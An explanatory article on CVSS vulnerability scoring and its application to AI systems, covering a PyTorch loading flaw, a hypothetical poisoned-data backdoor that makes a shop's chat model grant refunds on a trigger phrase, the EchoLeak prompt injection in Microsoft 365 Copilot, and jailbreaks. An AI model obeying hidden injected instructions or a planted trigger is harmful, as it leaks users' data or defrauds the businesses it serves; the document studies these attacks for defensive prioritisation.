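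Suppliers do not always make this adjustment. The developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, had tried to fix an earlier flaw by turning on the restricted loader. Corgea's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw* reproduces an advisory warning that this fix did not work with PyTorch versions before 2.6.0, and lists the resulting flaw at 9.8. But the person who runs vLLM normally chooses which model it loads, so an attacker would have to persuade that person to pick a malicious one. That is closer to the 7.8 reading.

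### The eleven metrics of CVSS 4.0

CVSS 4.0 has 11 base metrics. Attack vector and privileges required work much as before, and the main changes are to the others:

| Metric | Values | PyTorch flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network, adjacent, local, physical | Network |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low, high | Low |
| Attack requirements (AT) | None, present | None |
| Privileges required (PR) | None, low, high | None |
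| User interaction (UI) | None, passive, active | None |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability of the vulnerable system (VC, VI, VA) | High, low, none | High for all three |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability of subsequent systems (SC, SI, SA) | High, low, none | None for all three |

FIRST has split the old attack-complexity metric into two. Attack complexity now covers defences the attacker must get around, such as the random arrangement of a program's memory. Attack requirements covers conditions that arise from how the system runs, such as a split-second gap between two operations in which the attacker must act.

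User interaction is "passive" if the victim does something ordinary, such as visiting a web page that an attacker has altered. It is "active" if the victim takes a specific, conscious step, such as importing a file. Loading a downloaded model would usually count as active.

The two sets of impacts replace scope. The vulnerable system is the one that contains the flaw, and subsequent systems are any others harmed through it. If an attacker used a compromised PyTorch process to read the shop's separate customer database, the database would be a subsequent system. GitHub chose "none" for all three subsequent impacts. This is reasonable for a library, because analysts should count only outcomes they are confident an attacker can achieve. If all three were "high", the score would be 10.0.

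### From eleven metrics to 9.3

CVSS 4.0 sorts vectors into groups, looks up the score for a vector's group, and then subtracts a small amount based on where the vector falls within the group. Version 3.1 used a formula instead.

The grouping uses six equivalence sets, EQ1 to EQ6. Each takes a few related metrics and reduces them to a level, with 0 the most severe:

| Set | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | PyTorch flaw |
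|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQ1: AV, PR, UI | Network, none and none | At least one of those three values, but not all, and not physical | Physical, or none of those values | 0 |
| EQ2: AC, AT | Low and none | Anything else | | 0 |
| EQ3: VC, VI, VA | VC and VI both high | At least one high, but not both VC and VI | None high | 0 |
| EQ4: SC, SI, SA | A threat to human safety | No safety threat, but at least one high | Neither | 2 |
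| EQ5: exploit maturity | Attackers are using the flaw | Example attack code is public | No known attack or code | 0 |
| EQ6: VC, VI, VA and the user's priorities | High impact on something very important to the user | No such impact | | 0 |

EQ5 and EQ6 use threat and environmental metrics. When these are missing, the calculation uses worst-case values, so the PyTorch flaw gets level 0 in EQ5 even though GitHub's vector contains no evidence of attacks. The safety level in EQ4 also depends on the user's own settings.

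The six levels, written in order, form the MacroVector, which here is 000200. The levels can be combined in 324 ways, but 54 are impossible because a flaw with no high impact in EQ3 cannot have a high impact in EQ6. A lookup table gives a score for each of the remaining 270 MacroVectors, and the score for 000200 is 9.3.

The score in the table belongs to the most severe vectors in the group. The calculator then interpolates, which lowers the score for milder vectors:

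1. For each equivalence set, it counts how many steps the vector is below the most severe combination at the same level. EQ3 and EQ6 count together because they share metrics.
2. It divides that number by the number of steps the method allows for the level.
3. It multiplies the result by the gap between the MacroVector's score and the score of the next less severe MacroVector in that set.
4. It averages these amounts, leaving out any set that has no less severe level, and subtracts the average from the score in the table.

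The PyTorch vector has the most severe values in every set except EQ4, where its three subsequent impacts are "none", each one step below the "low" values at the top of that level. The calculator leaves EQ4 out because it is already at its least severe level, so the deduction is zero and the score stays at 9.3.

The score would still be 9.3 if all three subsequent impacts changed from "none" to "low", even though FIRST designed the small adjustments so that any change in a metric would move the score by at least 0.1.

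A vector from another scorer shows the deduction at work. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU109603 Deserialization of Untrusted Data in PyTorch* (2025) agrees with GitHub on every base metric except user interaction, which it rates as active. Leaving aside the threat metric that it also includes, the calculation is:

- EQ1 moves to level 1, so the MacroVector is 100200, which has a score of 8.7.
- "Active" is one step below "passive", the most severe value that fits this level with the other metrics unchanged. The method allows four steps.
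- The next MacroVector in EQ1, 200200, has a score of 7.0. The gap is 1.7, and a quarter of that is 0.425.
- The other three amounts in the average are zero, so the deduction is 0.425 ÷ 4, or about 0.11.
- 8.7 − 0.11 = 8.59, which rounds to 8.6.

Applying the same method to all three readings gives a narrower range than version 3.1:

| Reading | CVSS 3.1 | CVSS 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Local, a user opens the file | 7.8 | 8.4 |
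| Network, a user has to act | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Network, nobody has to act | 9.8 | 9.3 |

The choice of reading changes the score by 2.0 points under version 3.1 and by 0.9 under version 4.0. Under both versions, it determines whether the flaw is rated high or critical, and therefore whether a company that fixes only critical flaws immediately would fix this one immediately.

### Where the numbers come from

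Numbers such as 6.42 and 8.22 come from fitting the formula to a committee's judgments of severity, not from physical measurements. For CVSS 3, the committee that maintains the system assigned severity levels to a set of real vulnerabilities, then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until the scores roughly matched those levels. FIRST accepted deviations of up to 0.5, so a combination the committee rated high could score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3.

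The committee did not publish enough data for anyone to repeat that work, so Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) tested the result differently in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*. They asked 12 committee members to compare the severity of the 66 vectors that accounted for 90 per cent of the vulnerabilities in the NVD. A voting procedure combined the 12 sets of answers into one ranking. The researchers then looked for the set of scores that fit this ranking and was closest to the official scores.

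The official scores differed from that set by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most. Mell and colleagues conclude that the formula represents the experts' opinion well and that people can use it without understanding how it works.

The experts in the study belonged to the committee that maintains CVSS, and the voting removed their disagreements before the comparison. The study therefore shows that the formula reproduces its maintainers' combined judgement, not that flaws with higher scores do more damage. It also suggests that the formula is a minor source of error in the PyTorch case, because the 2.0-point gap between the readings is about 15 times the average error that the study measured.

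For version 4.0, FIRST used expert opinion more directly. With threat and environmental metrics included, this version has about 15 million possible vectors, too many to rank, so the committee asked experts to compare the 270 groups of vectors. It treated each comparison as a match won by the more severe group, and ranked the groups with Elo, the rating system used for chess players. Five of the committee's 30 or more members then marked where they thought the boundaries between low, medium, high and critical should fall, and the committee averaged their answers. Finally, an algorithm spread the groups over the scores available within each band.

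The critical label on the PyTorch flaw therefore depends partly on where five people set the cutoff. They chose it to keep the labels consistent with version 3, which helps companies whose contracts or repair deadlines refer to those labels.

### How far scorers agree

The NVD compares its own CVSS 3.1 values with those from each CVE Numbering Authority (CNA). NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 06/28/2026* (2026) covers 40 vulnerabilities with eight metrics each. GitHub and NIST, which runs the NVD, agreed on 262 of the 320 values, or 81.9 per cent.

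A score depends on all eight metrics, and GitHub and NIST agreed on all eight for only three of the 40 vulnerabilities. The largest gap was for CVE-2026-48776, where they agreed on four metrics. GitHub's values give a score of 4.2 (medium), and NIST's give 9.1 (critical).

Attack complexity accounted for 19 of the 58 disagreements. In all 19, GitHub chose "high" and NIST chose "low", because NIST's analysts had not found a race condition, a secret specific to the target or a need to intercept traffic. Several other disagreements arose because NIST assumed a high impact when the description mentioned no limit. These disagreements reflect differences in policy as much as mistakes, since NIST has to work from public information and GitHub may know about obstacles missing from the public description.

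The 81.9 per cent figure is not a stable measure of agreement. It was 77.5 per cent in the NVD's report for 10 May 2025 and 89.4 per cent in its report for 30 May 2025, each based on 40 vulnerabilities. The 2026 sample may also exaggerate the disagreement, because NIST no longer rescores vulnerabilities routinely and may choose those whose scores look wrong.

GitHub and NIST agreed on the attack vector for all 40. NIST's analysts can read GitHub's advisories before they choose their own values, so this is weaker evidence that the metric is easy to score than agreement between two independent assessments would be. Other research suggests that it is not easy. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Wunder and colleagues in which 68 per cent of participants changed their ratings when they assessed the same vulnerabilities again. The attack vector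 and privileges required metrics caused particular trouble.

### Using language models to score vulnerabilities

The number of new records makes automated scoring attractive. Jafarikhah and colleagues prompted six language models to assign the eight CVSS 3.1 base metrics from the descriptions of more than 31,000 vulnerabilities published since 2019. The prompt included two worked examples. It left out the CVE numbers because a model might reproduce a memorized vector for a number instead of deriving one from the description.

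GPT-5 did best, with 79.0 per cent of its values matching the published ones. Always choosing the most common value for each metric would have matched 57.4 per cent. The results varied considerably by metric:

| Metric | Always choosing the most common value | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| User interaction | 63.3% | 89.0% |
| Attack vector | 72.7% | 88.0% |
| Attack complexity | 83.9% | 84.7% |
| Integrity | 37.3% | 78.1% |
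| Scope | 67.8% | 76.7% |
| Confidentiality | 45.4% | 76.1% |
| Privileges required | 49.5% | 71.6% |
| Availability | 39.7% | 68.0% |

GPT-5's high accuracy on attack complexity is less than one percentage point better than answering "low" every time would achieve. Getting the whole vector right is much harder than getting one metric right. If the errors were independent, GPT-5 would match all eight values for about 15 per cent of vulnerabilities. The real share is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in the same difficult records.

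Combining the models helped little. In a separate test, the best combination for each metric averaged 79.5 per cent, compared with 78.6 per cent for GPT-5 alone. The models often failed on the same records, and all six got availability wrong for 28.7 per cent of them. Jafarikhah and colleagues blame descriptions that leave out necessary facts, such as whether the attacker needs an account. Longer descriptions did not noticeably improve the results.

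The study treats the published values as correct, although GitHub and NIST often disagree about them. Some of the models' "errors" may therefore be defensible. A model could also match the published values closely by learning the CNAs' habits, including bad ones.

The PyTorch record leaves out facts that a scorer needs. According to the record, the flaw allows remote command execution when somebody loads a model with `weights_only=True`. The record does not specify who supplies the model or whether a person has to choose it, so it fits all three readings. All six models in the study are more than a year old, and newer ones would probably do better, but even they could not find the missing facts in the description. An AI agent with access to the source code of the shop's assistant could find them by tracing every call to `torch.load` and checking where each file comes from. It could then score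 the flaw for the assistant, which would be more useful to the shop than another guess at the score for PyTorch.

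## Scoring flaws in weights, training data and model behaviour

The same backdoor in a model can score 5.3, 7.5 or 10.0 under CVSS 3.1, depending on what analysts decide is broken, how an attack would reach it and what the attacker gains. With a flaw in PyTorch, analysts can disagree about how an attack would reach it, but they know which function is broken and what an attacker gains.

### A backdoor in the base model

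Suppose somebody poisoned the training data of the shop's base model so that the model agrees to anything a user asks after typing a certain phrase. Anyone who types the phrase into the support chat can get a refund. The developer has confirmed the backdoor, and an analyst has to score it.

Privileges Required and User Interaction are easier to score than the other CVSS metrics. If the chat is open to everyone, Privileges Required is None because the attacker needs no account. User Interaction is also None because nobody besides the attacker has to do anything.

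One analyst might treat the model as the vulnerable system, and another the whole assistant. If it is the model, the case resembles a flaw in a software library, so analysts should score the reasonable worst case. For a general-purpose model, that could be an agent that runs commands on a company's servers, so almost every backdoor of this kind would score 10.0. But analysts should also count only outcomes they are confident of, and they can't be confident about what an unknown application lets the model do.

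An attacker who plants a back door in a model's training data acts once during training and again when typing the trigger phrase in the chat. Analysts should score the second step, because the CVSS metrics for attack vector and privileges required measure how hard it is to exploit a flaw that already exists. A back door in ordinary software doesn't get a lower score because the programmer who wrote it first had to get a job at the company. The choice of step can change the score considerably. If planting the examples required an administrator's login on the developer's own machines, scoring that step would give a "local" attack vector and "high" privileges required, and a serious loss of integrity would score 4.4. Scoring the typing of the phrase would change those values to "network" and "none" and raise the score to 7.5.

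Suppose the phrase succeeds in only 40 per cent of conversations. CVSS 3.1 rates attack complexity as low if the attacker can expect repeatable success. "Low" is the fairer rating here, because an attacker who can keep opening new chats has a 92 per cent chance of at least one refund in five attempts, if the attempts are independent. That rating would be harder to defend if the shop blocked customers after one refused request. The argument for "high", which would reduce the score from 7.5 to 5.9, is that the attacker can't control the randomness in the model's answers.

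A wrong answer that an attacker can dictate counts as a loss of integrity, because FIRST's definition of integrity covers the trustworthiness of information. On a stricter reading, integrity is intact because the weights are exactly the ones the developer published and nobody has altered any stored data. All three impacts would then be "none" and the score would be 0. If the loss is counted, it is low when the attacker has little control over the consequences and high when the false information does direct, serious damage. A wrong answer about opening hours would be low, while wrongly approving a large refund is closer to high.

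The table shows the results under both versions of CVSS when the attack is defined as typing the phrase and its complexity is rated low.

| Reading of the backdoor | CVSS 3.1 | CVSS 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No impact, because no stored data changed | 0 | 0 |
| Low loss of integrity in the model's answers | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| High loss of integrity in the model's answers | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| High loss of integrity, which also reaches the payment system | 8.6 | 9.2 |
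| The refund tool lets the attacker take over the assistant and other systems | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Under CVSS 3.1, exploitability is 3.89 in every row. A low loss of integrity adds 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.41, and a high one adds 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. The sums, 5.30 and 7.48, round up to 5.3 and 7.5. The scope changes in the last two rows, so the formula for changed scope applies there.

### What version 4.0 improves

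CVSS 4.0 handles the refund tool better than version 3.1, in which a changed scope with a high integrity impact does not show which system was damaged. Version 4.0 has two sets of impacts, so an analyst can record both the model's false answers and the resulting false refunds in the payment system.

Version 4.0 also reduces the effect of some disagreements on the score. Suppose one analyst draws the boundary around the model and counts the payment system as a second affected system, while another treats the assistant and its payments as a single system. Their scores would be 8.6 and 7.5 under version 3.1, but 9.2 and 8.7 under version 4.0. Similarly, an analyst who regards the 40 per cent success rate as an obstacle can record it under attack requirements, which lowers the version 4.0 score from 8.7 to 8.2. The equivalent choice under version 3.1 lowers the score by 1.6 points.

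Version 4.0 does not specify whether a wrong answer is a low or high loss of integrity, and that choice still changes the score by 1.8 points. As with the PyTorch flaw, low damage to other systems does not raise the score, so it would stay at 8.7 if the fraudster could get only £20 at a time.

### A data leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Prompt injections that leak data are easier to score. One example is CVE-2025-32711, or EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. According to a post reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711*, an attacker's email sits unread until an employee asks a routine question and Copilot retrieves the email as background. Instructions hidden in the email can then make Copilot disclose data. Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) lists chat histories, documents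 and SharePoint content among the data at risk. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. There was no evidence that attackers had used it.

Microsoft's score is 9.3, according to the vector in Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Intruder lists a score of 7.5, marked "primary", which appears to be the NVD's. The two vectors agree on six of the eight metrics:

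| Scope | Integrity | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | None | 7.5 (apparently the NVD's) |
| Unchanged | Low | 8.2 |
| Changed | None | 8.6 |
| Changed | Low | 9.3 (Microsoft's) |

Both choices of scope are defensible. Microsoft could reasonably say the damage crossed a boundary, because the documents are in SharePoint, which has its own access controls, but someone who regards Microsoft 365 as one service would disagree. Whether the shop's payment system is part of its assistant is the same question, and version 4.0 was meant to reduce the effect of such choices. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the version 4.0 score as pending.

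Both vectors also record that no user interaction is needed, although an employee has to ask Copilot a question. If Microsoft had counted that question as interaction, its score would have been 8.2. Microsoft's vector also records that no exploit was known and that an official fix existed. Those two facts would lower the base score of 9.3 to 8.1, but the sources that quote a score for the flaw give the base score.

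Despite these differences, both scorers rated the loss of confidentiality as high. A company's documents have owners and access rules, so an analyst can determine who was allowed to read a file and who could read it after the attack. The flaw is also in a named product whose supplier can fix it.

### Harmful text

Suppose instead that a user gets the shop's assistant to explain how to make a poison by using a jailbreak, an input that makes a model ignore its restrictions. No private data has leaked and the service is still running. The integrity metric doesn't fit well either, because the explanation may be accurate, which is what makes it dangerous.

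An analyst could score the jailbreak as 0, or count the broken restriction as a low loss of integrity, which gives 5.3. Either way, a jailbreak that only made the assistant insult a customer would get the same score. The analyst could score the two differently by rating the poison instructions as a high loss of integrity, but would then be using the integrity metric to measure how dangerous the text is.

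CVSS 4.0 lets users record that a flaw threatens human safety through a subsequent system. This works for a pump or a medical device that an attacker can control, but it is hard to justify for a person who reads a model's answer and then decides to act on it. The number of people at risk would also depend on who was asking and whether they could find the same information elsewhere.

### The 56-attack study

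Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether existing scoring systems can tell attacks on language models apart. They took eight attacks of each of seven types:

- jailbreaks by attackers who can see the model's weights
- jailbreaks by attackers who cannot
- prompt injection
- evasion, in which small changes to the input cause a wrong classification
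- extraction of data from the model
- inference, in which an attacker works out whether the training data included a certain text
- poisoning and backdoors

The researchers scored each attack with CVSS and three other systems. DREAD gives each of five factors, including damage and reproducibility, a score out of ten. The OWASP Risk Rating uses a longer list of factors that includes financial and reputational damage. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree to assign a priority instead of a number. GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity each rated the attacks. The researchers then reviewed the reasoning, queried apparent mistakes and combined the three sets of values.

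They then measured how much each metric varied within each type of attack. For numerical ratings they used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. It was low for most DREAD factors. For damage, it was below 10 per cent in five of the seven types, and the highest value for any factor was 21 per cent, for the reproducibility of prompt injections. The OWASP ratings for attackers' motivation and opportunity also hardly varied. SSVC put 47 of the 56 attacks in its most urgent category.

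For CVSS, Mansour Bahar and Wazan used entropy to measure how much each metric varied across the eight poisoning attacks. Entropy is 0 if all eight have the same value and 1 if they split evenly between two values. It was 1.00 for privileges required, 0.95 for scope, 0.81 for attack complexity, 0.54 for attack vector, and 0 for user interaction and all three impact metrics. The researchers conclude that existing scoring systems are inadequate for attacks on language models, mainly because the values vary too little to tell the attacks apart.

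The CVSS scores themselves varied more than this conclusion suggests. They ranged from 5.3 to 9.3, with 22 attacks rated medium, 32 high and two critical. (Four of the printed scores do not match their vectors. One jailbreak has a score of 5.4, for instance, where the formula gives 3.7.)

The study also has no comparison group, so it does not show whether ordinary software flaws vary more. Jafarikhah and colleagues' figures for the most common value of each metric allow a rough comparison.

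| Metric | Values for the 56 attacks | Share with the most common value | Same share for ordinary vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | 55 network, 1 local | 98% | 73% |
| Attack complexity | 29 low, 27 high | 52% | 84% |
| Privileges required | 49 none, 7 low | 88% | 50% |
| User interaction | 50 none, 6 required | 89% | 63% |
| Scope | 34 changed, 22 unchanged | 61% | 68% |
| Confidentiality | 31 low, 16 high, 9 none | 55% | 45% |
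| Integrity | 35 high, 19 none, 2 low | 63% | 37% |
| Availability | 56 none | 100% | 40% |

The average share is 76 per cent for the attacks on AI and 57 per cent for ordinary vulnerabilities. The attacks are more alike by CVSS's measures, although attack complexity distinguishes between them much better than it does between ordinary vulnerabilities.

Part of the similarity comes from the choice of attacks. None of the seven types aims to exhaust a model's computing resources, so availability never varied, as expected. Eight methods of extracting private data all threaten confidentiality, so a good scoring system should give them similar confidentiality scores, but measuring variation within each type makes that agreement look like a fault.

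A more serious problem is that the scores for the eight poisoning attacks often depended more on which model was rating than on which attack it was rating. GPT-4o gave the same CVSS vector to six of the eight, and so did Perplexity with a different vector. Llama used only two vectors for all eight. The three models often disagreed about the same attack. They scored BackdoorLLM, a set of backdoors, 7.7, 10.0 and 7.5, and combining their values metric by metric produced a vector that none of them had chosen, with a score of 9.3.

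The human review also affected how much the scores varied. The researchers asked GPT-4o for distinct evaluations after it gave two jailbreaks identical OWASP ratings, and it changed three of the values. But they accepted Llama's explanation that the attacks were similar when it gave three other jailbreaks identical DREAD ratings.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan checked their method on nine older vulnerabilities with published scores, and it matched 66 of the 68 CVSS values. But these vulnerabilities had been public for years, so the models may have memorised the answers. Even GPT-5, a newer model, did much worse when Jafarikhah and colleagues withheld the CVE numbers.

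The study therefore gives good reason to think that attack vector, privileges and user interaction barely distinguish between attacks that arrive through a chat window. It does not show that CVSS would fail if raters scored consistently. One of its suggestions, to include an attack's success rate, would help in scoring the backdoor that works 40 per cent of the time.

### AIVSS, a score for AI agents

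The main proposed alternative, OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), builds on CVSS. OWASP designed it for agents, on the theory that an agent's freedom to act makes an ordinary flaw more dangerous. OWASP released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026, according to Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026). The security company Spektion still listed it as current in mid-2026 and called it early-stage.

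The calculation starts from a CVSS 4.0 base score:

```
Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
AIVSS  = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor
```

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if a working example exists and 0.50 if no exploit is known. The default is 0.97. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or no protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong, tested protection.

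Each of the ten factors scores 0, 0.5 or 1. The last column gives plausible values for the shop's assistant.

| Factor | What earns the full 1.0 | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in live or critical systems without human approval | 1.0 |
| Tools | Broad, powerful tools | 0.5 |
| Language | Plain-language requests directly drive planning and tool use | 1.0 |
| Context | Broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions | 0.5 |
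| Non-determinism | Outcomes vary widely, with weak safeguards | 1.0 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Memory lasts from one session to the next | 0.5 |
| Identity | Can take on different roles or permissions | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Complex coordination with other agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code | 0 |
| **Sum** | | **5.0** |

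If the backdoor's CVSS score is 8.7, the uplift is 1.3 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 0.63, and the AIVSS score is 9.3. If the CVSS score is 6.9, the uplift is 1.50 and the AIVSS score is 8.4. AIVSS reduces the effect of choosing between a high and a low loss of integrity for the wrong answer, but the analyst still has to make that choice because AIVSS starts from a CVSS score.

In one of OWASP's worked examples, an attacker gradually shifts an online assistant's goals through conversation, so that it gives inaccurate results. The flaw's CVSS score is only 2.1. The ten factors add up to 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98 and the final score is 7.1, which is high. OWASP advises restricting the agent in such a case, because patching the underlying flaw would hardly reduce the danger.

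Without mitigations, the AIVSS formula amounts to a weighted average of the CVSS score and 10, with the ten factors setting the weight on the 10. In this example that weight is 0.63, so even a trivial flaw in the same agent would score at least 6.3. Across OWASP's ten worked examples, CVSS scores run from 2.1 to 9.4, while AIVSS scores run from 7.1 to 10.0. CVSS rates three of the ten as critical. AIVSS rates seven as critical and the other three as high. If the problem with CVSS is that it fails to separate attacks on AI, AIVSS makes that problem worse by squeezing the scores into a narrower range.

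The mitigation factor has the opposite effect. It is 0.67 for strong protection, so no flaw with that protection can score more than 6.7, and even one that gives an attacker complete control would be rated medium. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and says it will adjust it as organisations report their experience.

OWASP's examples show how to apply the formula, but they aren't evidence that two assessors would agree or that higher scores go with greater damage. Some examples also depart from OWASP's definitions. Persistence is supposed to measure how long an agent keeps its memory, but one example gives an agent with faulty logging 0.5 for persistence because the gaps in its logs last until someone fixes the fault. Removing that half point would change the score from 8.3 to 8.0.

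OWASP warns users not to average the scores or read much into decimals, because the difference between 5 and 6 does not mean the same as the difference between 9 and 10. This is good advice, but it conflicts with the formula, which subtracts a CVSS score from 10 and multiplies the remainder as if the intervals were equal.

AIVSS also gives little guidance on scoring flaws in model weights. OWASP describes a backdoored coding model in its section on supply chains, but the example it scores in that category is malicious code in a library, which CVSS already handles well.

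*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader scoring system based on more than 1,200 reported AI incidents, sorted into 29 groups of vulnerabilities. The system starts with likelihood and impact, adjusts the result for factors such as regulation, technical exposure and place of use, then runs simulations to estimate how far the score might vary. Because it starts from reported harm, it can cover dangerous advice or unfair decisions that do not breach confidentiality, integrity or availability. But someone has to estimate the likelihoods, and the composite score is hard to compare with the CVSS score for PyTorch. The score can also rise because a system falls under stricter regulation, even though this does not make the flaw more severe.

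### Scoring the whole application

There is a good case for keeping CVSS but using it to score the application instead of the model. Security teams already have tools, contracts and repair deadlines that use CVSS. The hardest decisions about the backdoor also become easier once the analyst knows what the model is connected to.

Three companies might use the same backdoored base model. The first uses it to draft replies that staff check before sending. Its analyst could defend a low loss of integrity and, since an outsider can still send in the trigger phrase, a score of 6.9. The second is the shop, where the model can issue refunds on its own, so 9.2 is reasonable. The third lets the model run commands on its servers with administrator permissions, which justifies 10.0. The scores differ because an attacker could do different things at each company, and each company can check its own facts.

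Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, score complete attack paths. They modelled a healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians, reads health records and calls outside tools. They then drew a tree of the steps that could lead to each of three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking records, and cutting off access to the system. To leak records, for example, an attacker might take control of the channel that carries prompts, either as a malicious user or by intercepting traffic, and then inject a prompt.

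They gave each step a CVSS 3.1 exploitability score and combined the scores along each path. Their analysis suggests that ordinary cyberattacks, attacks on the model and manipulative prompts often converge on a few main paths with shared weak points. A defence at one of those points can therefore make several attacks harder.

This is also their reply to Mansour Bahar and Wazan. They accept that CVSS ratings vary too little across individual attacks on language models, but argue that CVSS can still distinguish the paths those attacks form. In the shop, two prompt injections with identical vectors would belong to different paths if one worked in the public chat and the other first needed a stolen staff login.

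Some steps specific to language models had no CVE record to supply CVSS values, so Nagaraja and Bahsi had to state their own assumptions. They also based the harm on the attacker's goal instead of adding up the impacts of individual flaws. Unsafe medical advice therefore counts as interference with a procedure, whether or not an analyst would call it a loss of integrity. Somebody who knows the hospital still has to judge how bad the interference would be.

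The score for an attack path also depends on the rule used to combine its steps, because CVSS exploitability scores are not probabilities. Nagaraja and Bahsi analysed a model of a healthcare system rather than records of attacks on a real one, so the paths they rank highest may not be the ones attackers would choose.

The developer of the base model cannot score every application that uses it, but can publish the trigger's known effects, how often the trigger works, and a CVSS vector with the use it assumes, for example "the application shows the model's answers to a person and has no tools". The shop's staff would see that this assumption does not hold for them and could recalculate the score.

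## Deciding what to fix first and what a fix is

A team that fixes vulnerabilities in order of CVSS base score will spend most of its time on ones that nobody is known to have exploited. In *99% of critical vulnerabilities are never exploited by anyone*, Heaton (2026) counted 54,012 published vulnerabilities that scored at least 9.0 and found evidence of exploitation for 626 of them, or 1.2 per cent. Of the 1,733 vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, 188 scored below 7.0, so a company that fixed only high and critical vulnerabilities would have missed about one in nine.

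The base score still carries some information. In Heaton's data, attackers had used about 0.4 per cent of all vulnerabilities, and a critical flaw was nearly three times as likely as the average one to have been used. But that helps little when the number of vulnerabilities grows as fast as it did in 2026. Microsoft published 975 advisories in September and 1,415 in October, and Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that attackers had exploited three of the September flaws and one of the October flaws. They may still exploit some of the others.

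### Adding facts to the CVSS score

CVSS 4.0 has one threat metric, exploit maturity. Its values are "attacked", "proof-of-concept" (example attack code is public, but nobody has reported an attack) and "unreported". The environmental metrics let a company replace any base value with one that fits its own network, and state how much it needs confidentiality, integrity and availability on the affected machine.

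The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, from the committee that maintains CVSS (CVSS SIG), shows the effect. Its main example starts with the same 11 base values that GitHub chose for the PyTorch flaw, which give a score of 9.3. A firewall that keeps out the internet lowers the score to 8.7, and adding an intrusion-prevention system that recognises the attack lowers it to 7.7. Running the machine only at certain times leaves the score at 7.7, but also restricting access to administrators lowers it to 7.3. Finally, setting exploit maturity to "proof-of-concept" lowers it to 6.4.

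The threat metric can only lower a score, because the base score already assumes that attackers have a working exploit. A medium flaw that criminals are using today therefore stays medium. It moves up the queue only if someone lowers the scores of the flaws above it, which requires facts about the company's own machines for each flaw.

### Lists and forecasts of exploitation

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws for which the agency has evidence of attacks. The list is short enough to act on, with 324 additions between 1 January and 27 November (KBY Technologies, *CISA KEV 2026*, 2026). Still, organisations fully fixed only about a quarter of KEV flaws in a year, and the median patch took 43 days, up from 32, according to Verizon's 2026 breach report, as cited in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it* (Heaton, 2026).

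The catalogue is also incomplete. CISA added 203 flaws in the first eight months of 2026, by KBY's monthly figures, while Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that pools CISA's list with several others, counted 674 in eight months. A flaw joins a list only after somebody has noticed an attack, which may be too late. According to Pogorelec (2026), who covers a report by the security company Rapid7, 71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure.

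The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a machine-learning model that estimates, for each published CVE, the probability that someone will exploit it in the next 30 days. According to SANS, a security training organisation, it uses about 1,400 signals, including public exploit code and threat reports, and updates them daily.

Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares the forecast with the common rule of fixing everything that scores 7 or more under CVSS. The company took about 239,000 scored vulnerabilities and checked which ones attackers went on to exploit in the following 30 days:

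| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of exploited flaws covered | Share of fixes that were for exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | 6% |
| EPSS v4, set to similar coverage | 6% | About the same | 47% |

Choosing half of the flaws at random would cover half of the exploited ones, so the CVSS rule is only about one and a half times as good as chance. EPSS is about 12 times as good as chance. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a further gain for the version released in June 2026. That version scored 0.633 on a ranking test, compared with 0.514 for its predecessor and about 0.025 for random guessing.

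Empirical Security builds EPSS and sells support for it, so it is evaluating its own product. It also counts exploitation broadly, reporting activity against about 12,000 vulnerabilities a month. That is seven times Heaton's confirmed total for all years, presumably because its sensors detect attempts as well as successful break-ins. A stricter count would probably still show a large gap between the two rules. But EPSS forecasts attacks anywhere in the world, which is different from forecasting what a fraudster targeting one particular shop will do.

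### A decision instead of a score

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), the decision-tree method that Mansour Bahar and Wazan tried on attacks against language models, uses the answers to a few questions about a flaw to choose an action, such as fixing it immediately or waiting for the next scheduled update. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Assessment With SSVC* presents SSVC as a complement to CVSS. CERT/CC objects to the numerical CVSS score, which people often misread. To show that the score is unnecessary, its analysts derived CVSS 4.0 labels such as "high" and "critical" from the six equivalence sets without calculating a number.

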